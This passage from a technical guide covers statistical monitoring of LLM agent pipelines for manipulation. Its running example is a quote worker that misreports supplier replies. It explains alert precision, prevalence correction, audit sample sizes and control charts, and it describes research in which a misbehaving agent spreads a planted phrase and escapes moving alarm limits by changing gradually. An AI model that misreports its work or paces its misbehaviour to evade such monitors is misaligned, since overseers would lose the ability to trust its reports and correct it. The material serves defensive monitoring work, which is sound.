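Every signal in that table can have causes other than manipulation, so a monitor that relies on these signals will flag some runs that involve none. If manipulation is rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones by a hundred to one, even when the monitor looks accurate in tests.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the purchasing assistant's runs is manipulative, or 10 of its 100,000 runs a day. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90 per cent of the manipulative runs (its sensitivity) and flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). On an average day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are manipulative, is about 9 / 1,009, or 0.9 per cent.

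More generally, if *π* is the share of runs that are manipulative, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Catching more manipulation barely improves the result. A monitor that caught all 10 manipulative runs would still have a precision of only 1 per cent, because the 1,000 false alerts would remain. The operator has to lower *f* instead:

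| Precision wanted | False-positive rate needed | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.081 per cent | 81 |
| 50 per cent | 0.009 per cent | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 1 |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every true one, though a patient team might accept 90 alerts a day with nine real ones among them. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run such experiments with computer security staff. In his example, a computer network has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. By his standard, the purchasing monitor's false-positive rate is more than a hundred times too high.

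The false-positive rate also has to be measured per run. A monitor that checks each of a run's seven model calls separately and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them will flag 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 per cent, of innocent runs if its errors are independent. That is about 6,800 false alerts a day.

Precision measured in a test can mislead in the same way. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behaviour by agents, reports precision for a setting in which 8 per cent of cases are unethical. The purchasing monitor would have a precision of 89 per cent there, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

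One remedy is to run a second check on flagged runs. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors are independent, both checks will flag about 8 manipulative and 10 innocent runs each day, and precision will rise to 45 per cent. But a genuine deadline could cause false alarms from both a word list for urgency and a language model reading the same message. A comparison with tool records is a better second check because its errors tend to have different causes. Another option is to wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

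### Estimating how common manipulation is

An operator can estimate how many runs are manipulative without knowing which ones. Let *p* be the share of runs that the monitor flags and *c* its specificity, the share of innocent runs that it correctly leaves alone (1 − *f*). The flagged runs are a mixture of true and false alerts, so

*p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

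*π* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

The Rogan-Gladen estimator originated in epidemiology in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review its use in that field in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' output.

If the monitor flags 1.2 per cent of runs, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, the estimated share of manipulative runs is 0.002 / 0.89, or about 0.22 per cent, which would be some 225 runs a day. If the specificity is really 98.8 per cent, the estimate is zero, because false alerts account for every flag, and at 98.5 per cent it is negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity is really 70 per cent, the estimate rises only to 0.29 per cent.

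The operator therefore needs to know the specificity very precisely, and has to measure it on labelled runs. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*π*² / *m* + *c*(1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)² / *r*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of runs monitored, *m* the number of manipulative runs used to measure sensitivity and *r* the number of innocent runs used to measure specificity. With 100,000 monitored runs, 100 labelled manipulative ones and 1,000 labelled innocent ones, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval then stretches from below zero to about 0.9 per cent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the last term, and bringing its contribution down to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 runs that somebody had established were innocent.

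Medical researchers have faced this problem with real data. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the test's specificity had been measured on only 32 people without HIV. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes a disputed antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. One reanalysis found that the specificity could be anywhere from 98.8 to 99.8 per cent, and estimated that between 0 and 2.1 per cent of people had antibodies.

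Studies of language models have the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels to estimate its judge's specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable, but an operator could easily read a zero on a dashboard as good news.

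Pinterest has measured rule-breaking content daily for over a year, using a language model as the labeller. The company normally reports the uncorrected rate, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). It applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds roughly 10% of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the purchasing example, the false-positive rate is more than 80% of the measured rate, so the correction is needed. Dobi and colleagues also estimate the labeller's error rates on items sampled in the same way as the rest, since a set of easy cases would give the wrong rates. Applying those rates to a new worker model requires the further assumption that the judge makes the same errors whichever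 model it is judging, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance.

### When an audit finds nothing

If human auditors read *n* randomly chosen runs and find no manipulation, the true rate could still be above zero. At a rate of *π*, the chance of finding no case is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for the highest rate still compatible with the result:

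upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

If an audit of n runs finds no manipulation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean audit of 300 runs therefore puts the rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but a system handling 100,000 runs a day could still produce nearly 1,000 manipulative ones. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean runs.

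A small audit that finds no manipulation is some evidence of safety, but often very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the security company APIsec, measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of a clean result at a higher rate by its probability at a lower one. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean audit of 5,000 runs gives a ratio of 0.78. An operator who had considered the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a 44 per cent probability. At the higher rate, an audit of this size would find nothing 61 per cent of the time.

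The limit rises if the auditors look for several kinds of manipulation. Suppose they check 300 runs for twenty kinds and find none. To be 95 per cent confident that all twenty limits hold together, they can allow each a 0.25 per cent chance of error, which roughly doubles each limit, from 3 / *n* to 6 / *n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with this problem of many possible events, none yet seen.

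The rule also assumes that the auditors would recognise a case. If they recognise only 70 per cent of manipulative runs, the limit becomes 3 / (0.7*n*), or 1.4 per cent after 300 clean runs. An automatic check may detect none. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could fail a conversation for a crash, a missing response or a breach of a few fixed rules, but not for low quality scores. Applying the rule of three to those 100 passes would give an upper limit on how often the gate fails conversations, but not on how often the agent makes mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this, because with *p* = 0 it gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the specificity.

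### How many runs it takes to see a rise

Suppose the quote worker's reports contradicted its tool records in 2 per cent of runs last month, and the operator wants to notice if this rises to 2.5 per cent. The usual standard is a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. Such a test reports a change in 5 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed, and detects a real change of this size 80 per cent of the time.

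With *n* runs in each period, the standard error of the difference between two observed rates is √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*). The test reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving gives

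*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Distinguishing a rate of 2 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent takes about 13,800 runs in each period. Kaur reports that distinguishing harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent takes 4,670 prompts per model, which agrees with the same formula.

A program that reads every trace would collect 13,800 runs in a little over three hours. Human auditors, or a program that checks only one small category of orders, would need far longer. Smaller changes take disproportionately more runs to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.25 per cent takes about 52,000 runs in each period.

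Suppose the worker begins to manipulate in one run in 10,000, and every such run adds a mismatch. The mismatch rate rises from 2 to 2.01 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 31 million runs before the change and as many after it, or ten months of traffic in each period. At this volume, a signal with a 2 per cent background rate can reveal manipulation that affects several runs in a thousand, but not manipulation that affects one in 10,000.

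### Why similar runs tell less

These formulas assume that runs are independent, but one customer may send twenty nearly identical orders with the same deadline and suppliers. If the quote worker misreports one of them, it will probably misreport the others, so reading a second order adds little information.

The standard adjustment, which Kaur applies to test prompts written from shared templates, divides the number of runs by the design effect

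1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per customer and *ρ* the correlation between runs from the same customer. A correlation of 0 means that one order tells nothing about the next, and 1 means that all of a customer's orders give the same result. Take the 400 replayed orders from 20 customers mentioned earlier. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 400 orders carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. Collecting more orders from the same customers soon stops helping, because the equivalent number can never exceed 20 / 0.1, or 200. New customers would add more.

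Comparing rates of 2 and 2.5 per cent would take about 47,000 runs instead of 13,800 if each customer placed 25 orders, with the same correlation. Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean audit. If each customer's runs are either all manipulative or all innocent, a clean audit of 300 runs from 20 customers is effectively a sample of 20. The upper limit is then 14 per cent of customers, whereas the rule of three, which treats runs as independent, would give 1 per cent of runs.

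Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into an exact interval, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation. Another method is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole scientific papers so that its intervals reflect the differences between them. An operator could resample by customer in the same way.

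### Watching 200 signals at once

Calculating seven signals for each of the six models, separately for five types of order, produces 210 series. Suppose the operator checks 200 of them daily and investigates any value more than three standard deviations from its usual mean, a common limit in factory control charts. A normally distributed series crosses that limit by chance on 0.27 per cent of days, so 200 series would produce an average of 0.54 false alarms a day (200 × 0.0027), or about one every two days. Hourly checks would produce about 13 a day.

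If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or 42 per cent. But signals from the same traces are rarely independent. For example, a burst of urgent orders might raise the urgency count for every worker. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they arrive in clusters. Several signals crossing their limits together can then look like confirmation of manipulation, even when they all have the same harmless cause.

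The operator can widen the limits to reduce false alarms, but real shifts then take longer to detect. To average one false alarm in 100 days across all 200 signals, each signal must have a 0.00005 probability of crossing its limit by chance on a given day, which requires limits of just over four standard deviations. A real shift of three standard deviations would cross the old limit on half of all days and the new one on about one day in seven.

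Limits based on the normal distribution produce more false alarms when a signal counts rare events, because such counts do not follow that distribution. If a signal counts confirmed false claims and averages one a day, its standard deviation is also one, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 4. The chance of a higher count is 0.37 per cent, whereas the normal distribution gives 0.13 per cent for that side. For such signals, the operator should set limits from the distribution of the counts.

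### Adding up weak evidence

According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), asking monitors to provide evidence helps little with misbehaviour that is spread across the context. For example, a worker might press slightly too hard in every message without writing a line that stands out enough for a monitor to quote.

Suppose a program scores each message for pressure, and innocent messages have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quote worker's messages have a mean of 0.3. If the program raises an alarm when any message in a set scores above 3, it will flag 29 per cent of manipulative sets of 100 messages and 13 per cent of innocent sets of the same size.

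Over 100 independent messages, shifts of 0.3 standard deviations each add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. Random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total grows only to √100 = 10. The total therefore shifts by 3 of its own standard deviations, or by 0.3 × √*n* for *n* messages. A limit of 3 standard deviations on the total would catch half of the manipulative sets of 100 messages and flag only 0.13 per cent of innocent ones.

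Kaur describes the same accumulation in terms of probability ratios, which multiply across independent observations, so their logarithms add. In this example, a manipulative message adds an average of 0.3² / 2 = 0.045 to the natural logarithm of the ratio. A hundred such messages add 4.5, or a factor of about 90. A single alert from the purchasing monitor provides the same factor, because the monitor flags manipulative runs 90 times as often as innocent ones. That factor produced a precision of only 0.9 per cent, so the evidence from a hundred messages is also not enough to overcome the rarity of manipulation.

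The total is useful only if the monitor adds up messages that belong together. A run has only seven model calls, and even if all seven had shifted, their total would move by 0.8 standard deviations. The 100 messages would therefore have to come from the same worker over 100 runs. Their total could show that the worker has a habit of pressing too hard, but not which orders it affected. Including unaffected messages quickly makes the shift harder to detect. If the worker presses too hard in only one message in ten, the average shift is 0.03 standard deviations, and the monitor needs 10,000 messages for the total to shift by 3. If it does so in one message in 10,000, the monitor needs 10 billion, or more than 270 years of the quote worker's reports.

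Monitoring also requires knowing what to score and whether manipulation raises or lowers the score. If flattery raises it and an appeal to authority lowers it, the two cancel in the total. Some problems don't shift the score of any single message. Zhang and colleagues describe a defect that arose when a customer asked about an order, asked two questions about caffeine and then wrote "just confirm my order". The agent could lose track of which order the customer meant, but a reader could discover this only by comparing turns. To detect such a defect, a monitor has to compare the turns in each conversation before it can add up scores.

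Independence matters here even more than in an audit. If the random parts of the 100 scores have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their total is 33 instead of 10, and the shift falls from 3 standard deviations to 0.9. At that correlation, adding more messages would never raise the shift above 0.95 standard deviations. Kaur similarly argues that an expert who tries to break a model with a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

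Finally, the operator must estimate the mean score of normal messages very accurately, because an error in it adds up across messages just as the effect of manipulation does. If the estimate is too low by 0.1 standard deviations, the total for 900 normal messages will appear too high by 3 of its own standard deviations.

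## Setting a baseline for a system that keeps changing

Even a well-estimated mean goes out of date in a live pipeline. Customers place different orders in December than in June, suppliers redesign their websites, and the operator replaces models and rewrites their instructions. The operator has to decide which past behaviour to use as a baseline for today's signals, and when to update that baseline.

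### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a signal over time between two alarm limits. The limits come from a reference period when the operator believes the pipeline behaved normally. Suppose the quote worker's mismatch rate averaged 2.0 per cent over 60 reference days, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If all 100,000 daily runs were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.044 points, but similar orders make the days vary more. With limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, any day below 1.7 or above 2.3 per cent raises an alarm.

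This kind of chart, called a Shewhart chart, tests each day's rate separately, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. If the true rate rises to 2.1 per cent, the daily rate exceeds 2.3 per cent only when random variation adds more than 0.2 points, which happens about once in 44 days.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence instead. Let *y* be the day's reading minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation. The operator updates a running total *C* each day:

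new *C* = max(0, old *C* + *y* − ½).

An alarm is triggered when *C* exceeds 5. Subtracting ½ keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the floor at zero stops a run of low readings from offsetting later high ones. Readings that stay one standard deviation above the mean add ½ to *C* each day, so it takes ten days to rise from 0 to 5. A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, is used to detect falls.

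*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At these settings, the CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly sooner, so the two are often run together.

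These figures assume that the reference mean is exactly right. If the normal mismatch rate is really 2.05 per cent, or moves there for a harmless reason, the second row of the table applies, and the CUSUM will raise a false alarm every 38 days on average instead of every 465. Its greater sensitivity to slight manipulation also makes it more prone to false alarms from slight, harmless drift.

### Turning agents' answers into one series

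Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested control charts on a group of agents that were supposed to keep changing. Their monitor doesn't read the messages that the agents send each other. It puts the same fixed questions to every agent at each time step and converts the answers into a single number for the whole system:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. If an agent answers a question several times, the monitor averages the lists.
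2. The monitor measures the distance between every pair of agents, and between each agent's answers at different times, by comparing these averages across all the questions.
3. Multidimensional scaling, a standard statistical technique, gives each agent a position at each time, with gaps that match the distances as closely as possible.
4. The monitor compares all the agents' positions at one time with all their positions at another, which gives a distance between the two times. It then arranges the times along a line in a similar way, and the chart plots where each time falls on that line.

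The series stays roughly level while the agents keep giving the same answers, and moves when enough of them start to answer differently. An operator could apply the method to the purchasing assistant by asking each worker fifty stored questions every hour, without access to any model's internals. But Helm and colleagues computed the positions for all times together, so each reading depended partly on later ones. A live monitor would have to fix the coordinates in advance, using a reference period.

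### Fixed and moving limits in a simulation

The main simulation had five agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, and 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other ten changed with a probability of 4 per cent per step. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions that no other agent had. At every step, it chose another agent, asked it five questions and stored the replies. To answer a question, an agent retrieved the three most relevant entries from its memory and gave the stored answer, or said that it didn't know.

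These agents had to change to do their job. When they never replaced a stored answer, their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 per cent. It stayed much higher when they stored new replies and gave recent memories more weight.

Helm and colleagues first set fixed limits using data from steps 100 to 300. As the agents learned new answers, the series later drifted below the reference mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although no agent was misbehaving. Moving limits, recalculated at each step from the previous 200 readings, followed the drift and avoided most of these false alarms.

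Next, one agent began to give a planted phrase instead of real answers. When it switched abruptly, the series jumped and several consecutive readings crossed the moving limits. When it switched gradually, the limits rose with the series and most readings stayed inside them, so a slow change can go unnoticed. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the abrupt switch and then partly recovered. After the gradual switch, it declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

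The agents only looked up answers, with no planning or reviewing, and all ran on the same model. Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each condition to estimate how often alarms occur. To reduce the cost, they replaced the language model in these runs with a short program that returns a stored answer if it finds one and passes on the planted phrase 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the real model did. The two versions behaved similarly when compared directly. Still, the alarm frequencies reflect how stored answers spread among lookup programs, and a quote worker that reads web pages and writes its own reports could change in other ways.

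Moving limits also gave some warning of gradual change. In simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with 50 questions, a gradual takeover raised the alarm rate to 1.4–1.8 times its usual level. But with 500 questions, the planted phrase sometimes reached more than half of the honest agents without an increase in alarms.

The misbehaving agent in these experiments followed a plan, but emergent manipulation is unplanned. It can still develop gradually, for instance if the operator adjusts the quote worker's instructions every week and keeps whichever version the orchestrator accepts most often. If the worker has no memory and its model and instructions stay the same between updates, there is less reason to expect a slow rise in manipulation, and a sudden rise after an update is more likely.

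### How a moving baseline absorbs a shift

Moving limits can also hide a sudden change after a while. Suppose a signal shifts upwards by 4 standard deviations and stays there, and that the limits come from the previous 200 readings. After ten steps, 10 of those 200 readings are from after the shift, a share of 0.05. They raise the window's mean by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 old standard deviations. They also widen its spread, because the window now mixes two groups of readings that lie 4 apart. The new standard deviation is

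√(1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4²) ≈ 1.33.

The next reading will on average be 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 old standard deviations above the window's mean, but only 3.8 / 1.33, or about 2.9, of the new ones. That is inside the three-standard-deviation limits. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the absorption continues like this:

| Readings in the window from after the shift | Distance of the expected reading from the mean, in estimated standard deviations | Chance that the next reading raises an alarm |
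|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 4.0 | 84 per cent |
| 10 of 200 | 2.9 | 43 per cent |
| 50 of 200 | 1.5 | 0.1 per cent |
| 200 of 200 | 0 | 0.3 per cent |

Helm and colleagues give an approximation that includes the movement of the mean but not the wider spread. It would therefore put the second distance at 3.8 and make the absorption look slower than it is. In fact, once a tenth of the window comes from after the shift, the expected reading is inside the limits, however large the shift was.

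The chart would almost certainly raise an alarm during the first ten steps, but the alarms would then stop by themselves. If nobody investigates on the first day, the absence of alarms a month later may look like evidence that the problem has gone away.

Helm and colleagues prove that if a shift changes only the mean of the signal, the chance of an alarm returns to exactly what it was before the shift once the whole window comes from after it. A CUSUM has the same problem if its reference mean also moves, because the new readings no longer differ from the reference and nothing further accumulates. With a fixed reference, the CUSUM keeps accumulating the shift, but also the effects of legitimate learning. Running a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together may leave fewer ways for a slow change to go undetected.

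### The learning-security tradeoff

Helm and colleagues call this conflict the learning-security tradeoff. A monitor should detect harmful drift without raising more alarms when agents learn about a real change in the world. Fixed limits will cause repeated alarms after any legitimate shift larger than they allow. Moving limits can miss harmful drift, because a range of harmful shifts can happen slowly enough to leave the alarm rate almost unchanged.

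The proof for moving limits assumes that, in normal operation, the readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution without extreme values. It also assumes that the effect of an agent's misbehaviour on the series grows in proportion to how often it misbehaves, up to some ceiling. The effect at each step must shrink as the misbehaviour becomes rarer, and the total effect must become more predictable as more agents take part. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption failed in their own simulation, and they did not derive the conditions on misbehaviour from observed behaviour. They suggest that the result would also hold for less regular data.

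They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor at all can meet both requirements against every adversary. Monitors with more information might do better. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a method that adapts to mild changes in a system's inputs while raising alarms about harmful changes, including changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For the purchasing assistant, the monitor would adapt if customers ordered more desks, but raise an alarm if the quote worker began reporting the same supplier replies less truthfully. WATCH does not disprove the conjecture, since adapting to mild changes in inputs is much easier than catching every slow adversary.

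Simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) show why knowing the correct outputs matters. A family of sequential tests that look for any change in the data detected only sharp changes consistently, and responded in much the same way to harmful and harmless slow changes. The evidence for a shift could also decrease over time as the new data came to look normal.

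The conjecture seems plausible for a monitor whose only input is a series of recent behaviour, because learning and corruption can produce the same series. But 40 of the 50 questions in Helm and colleagues' simulation had permanent answers. Agents that have learned those answers have no legitimate reason to start getting them wrong, so an operator could chart accuracy on those questions with fixed limits and ignore the other ten. Helm and colleagues did not test such a chart. Most practical ways to anchor a baseline also involve holding something fixed.

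### Frozen tasks and archived versions

The simplest baseline is a fixed set of stored tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set built from core workflows and past failures. The operator reruns it whenever the model, the instructions, the ranking of retrieved documents or the documents themselves change. The new outputs can differ from the old ones but must pass the same checks.

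For the purchasing assistant, the set could contain 200 orders with every supplier reply saved, so that later runs receive exactly the same information. Many of the orders should give the quote worker an opportunity to misreport, such as a supplier whose site times out, because a change in its behaviour then takes far fewer runs to detect. If the worker makes a false claim in 20 per cent of such tasks, detecting a rise to 30 per cent takes about 290 independent runs before an update and as many after it, compared with 13,800 for the same test to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent in ordinary traffic. The runs should use different orders, since repeats of the same few add little information.

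Frozen tasks also become outdated. After a year, they may include none of the products customers now order, and their old dates may lead a model to treat them differently from live requests. A worker could therefore behave well on the stored orders and badly on new ones.

The operator could also keep an archived version of the whole pipeline, run it on a random sample of live orders, and compare its reports with the current version's on the same orders. If customers become more demanding or suppliers' sites fail more often, both versions face the same conditions, so the difference between their mismatch rates should change less than either rate alone. Sampling 1 per cent of orders would add 1,000 runs a day, and it would take about two weeks to detect a difference between a mismatch rate of 2 per cent in the archived version and 2.5 per cent in the current one. The archived version must not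 place real orders, and it may ask a supplier something for which the live run has no saved reply.

No published test seems to have used a parallel archive to look for manipulation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the related precautions of pinning the model version where the provider allows it and running test cases that detect characteristic behaviour. A pinned version may still change. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test of safe encoding the next day, which suggested a silent change to the provider's infrastructure. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also found signs of unannounced changes in live services. An operator that runs the model on its own machines can keep a true archive, but one that rents the model depends on the provider, which may also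 retire the old version.

### Separate baselines for different work

A single baseline for all orders can trigger an alarm even when no model has changed. Suppose the quote worker's mismatch rate is 1 per cent for furniture and 4 per cent for computers, and a third of orders are for computers. The overall rate is 2 per cent. If computers grow to half of all orders, the overall rate rises to 2.5 per cent, even though the worker is as reliable as before on each type. In the earlier example, that rate is five standard deviations above the reference mean.

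A single baseline can also hide a real change in one category. If the rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in a category that makes up 2 per cent of orders, the overall rate rises only to 2.04 per cent. *Test Before You Deploy* found that the amount of change between versions of Claude varied by task. Code for database queries and user authentication stayed stable, while tasks with structured data changed more.

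*CASPER* (2026) presents a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a change. It works with slices, which are groups of related tasks on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. A single failed task may be due to chance, and an average over all tasks can hide a decline in one group.

Baselines should differ between model versions too. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) monitored models in 100-turn conversations about changing budgets, stock levels and schedules. A CUSUM threshold set on GPT-4o-mini produced no alarms in 12 conversations of constant difficulty, but the same threshold produced false alarms in 3 of 12 with Llama-3 70B. Although the CUSUM chart tracked accuracy rather than a signal of manipulation, there is no obvious reason to expect thresholds for manipulation signals to transfer better.

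Splitting the data too finely makes changes harder to detect. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor that followed a single conversation could reliably detect only falls in accuracy of at least about 50 percentage points. Pooling 6 conversations reduced this threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. A category that receives 1,000 orders a day would need about two weeks of data both before and after a change to reveal a rise in mismatches from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Each additional baseline also adds a chart that can raise false alarms. Separate baselines therefore make sense only for categories whose normal rates clearly differ, or in which manipulation would do the most harm.

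### Human audits as a fixed point

None of these comparisons shows which version is right, so the operator also needs some judgements from outside the pipeline. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that score the output of medical software, such as notes of consultations. The judge's scores may hold steady while clinicians who read a random sample find more notes without follow-up instructions. The paper proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge, using a CUSUM adjusted for the risk of each case. Researchers have applied related sequential tests retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

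A similar chart could track the purchasing reviewer. If auditors read 100 random orders a day and normally disagree with 5 of its verdicts, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 2.2. A lasting increase to just over 7 disagreements is then a shift of one standard deviation, which a CUSUM with the textbook settings would detect in roughly ten days. Risk adjustment would compare the result for each order with the disagreement rate expected for its type, so that a week with many difficult contracts isn't mistaken for a decline in the reviewer's performance.

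Disagreement may rise even if the reviewer hasn't changed, because the workers have changed, the orders have become harder, or the auditors have become stricter. To check the auditors, the operator could occasionally give them an order they have already judged, without telling them. Audits cover too few orders to find very rare manipulation, but they are the only anchor here that can reveal that a long-standing habit was wrong from the start.

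### When to start a new reference period

Every baseline eventually becomes obsolete. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring language models as a form of industrial quality control. Xie argues that when a monitoring chart signals that a system has entered a new regime, the operator may have to suspend the old statistical guarantees and rebuild them. Meanwhile, the operator can audit the system, have people review its work or switch off the affected feature.

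It is safer to start a new reference period, with new limits, only after a logged change, such as a new model, a revised instruction or a new group of customers. An alarm alone should not justify new limits, because resetting them makes the alarm disappear whatever caused it. If no logged change explains a shift, the old limits stay in force while people investigate.

Even when an update is logged, the new version of the quote worker may have learned to manipulate during training. Resetting the baseline on its first day would then count that behaviour as normal. Frequent resets can also hide a gradual increase. If 20 successive updates each raise the mismatch rate by 0.1 percentage points, none of them crosses limits set 0.3 points from the latest baseline, but the rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. The operator should therefore keep the oldest reliable baseline and compare every new version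 with both that and the previous version.

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) presents a test for this kind of comparison between two dates, using the same distances between answers as the later control chart. To test one agent, it pools the agent's answers from both dates, repeatedly shuffles them into two sets, and checks how often the two shuffled sets are as far apart as the real ones. If that rarely happens, the agent has probably changed.

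They applied it to 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. Each agent used the same small language model and a growing database of one member's tweets. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the agents answered 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets and chocolate, with 25 answers to each question. The largest changes in the answers about public health clustered in the two years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pattern for general politics was weaker and not statistically significant. The answers about sweets and chocolate also changed, but without any such pattern.

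An operator could borrow these control questions when comparing two versions of the quote worker. One set of stored orders would include a supplier that never replied, so a false report would help the worker gain approval. In the other set, all the suppliers would have replied, so a false report would gain nothing. If false claims become more common only in the first set, a general change in style or ability is a less likely explanation.

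The test wrongly reported a change in 5 to 10 per cent of simulated agents that had not changed, against a target of 5 per cent. Using more repeated answers or a modified version of the test brought the rate closer to the target. The test can't show whether the model, its database, its tools or its surroundings caused a change. Helm and colleagues point out that a test between two dates will count any natural drift as a change, so it is better suited to comparing the days just before and after an update than dates a year apart.

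After a reset, the CUSUM can start at 2.5 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 readings to 6. It makes false alarms only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 readings instead of one in 465. The higher start is useful just after an update, when a new problem is most likely.

### If the reference period already contained manipulation

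The quote worker may have been misreporting suppliers since launch. In that case the reference mean includes the false reports, and a control chart will show a stable process. An alarm would sound if the rate of false reports either rose or fell, so the operator might spend a week investigating an improvement.

Occasional manipulation during the reference period also widens the limits. Suppose it raised the signal by 4 standard deviations on one reference day in ten. The estimated mean would be 0.4 standard deviations too high, and the estimated standard deviation would be √(1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4²), or 1.56, times its true value. The upper limit would then be 5.1 true standard deviations above the true mean instead of 3, so the signal would usually stay below it on another day with the same manipulation.

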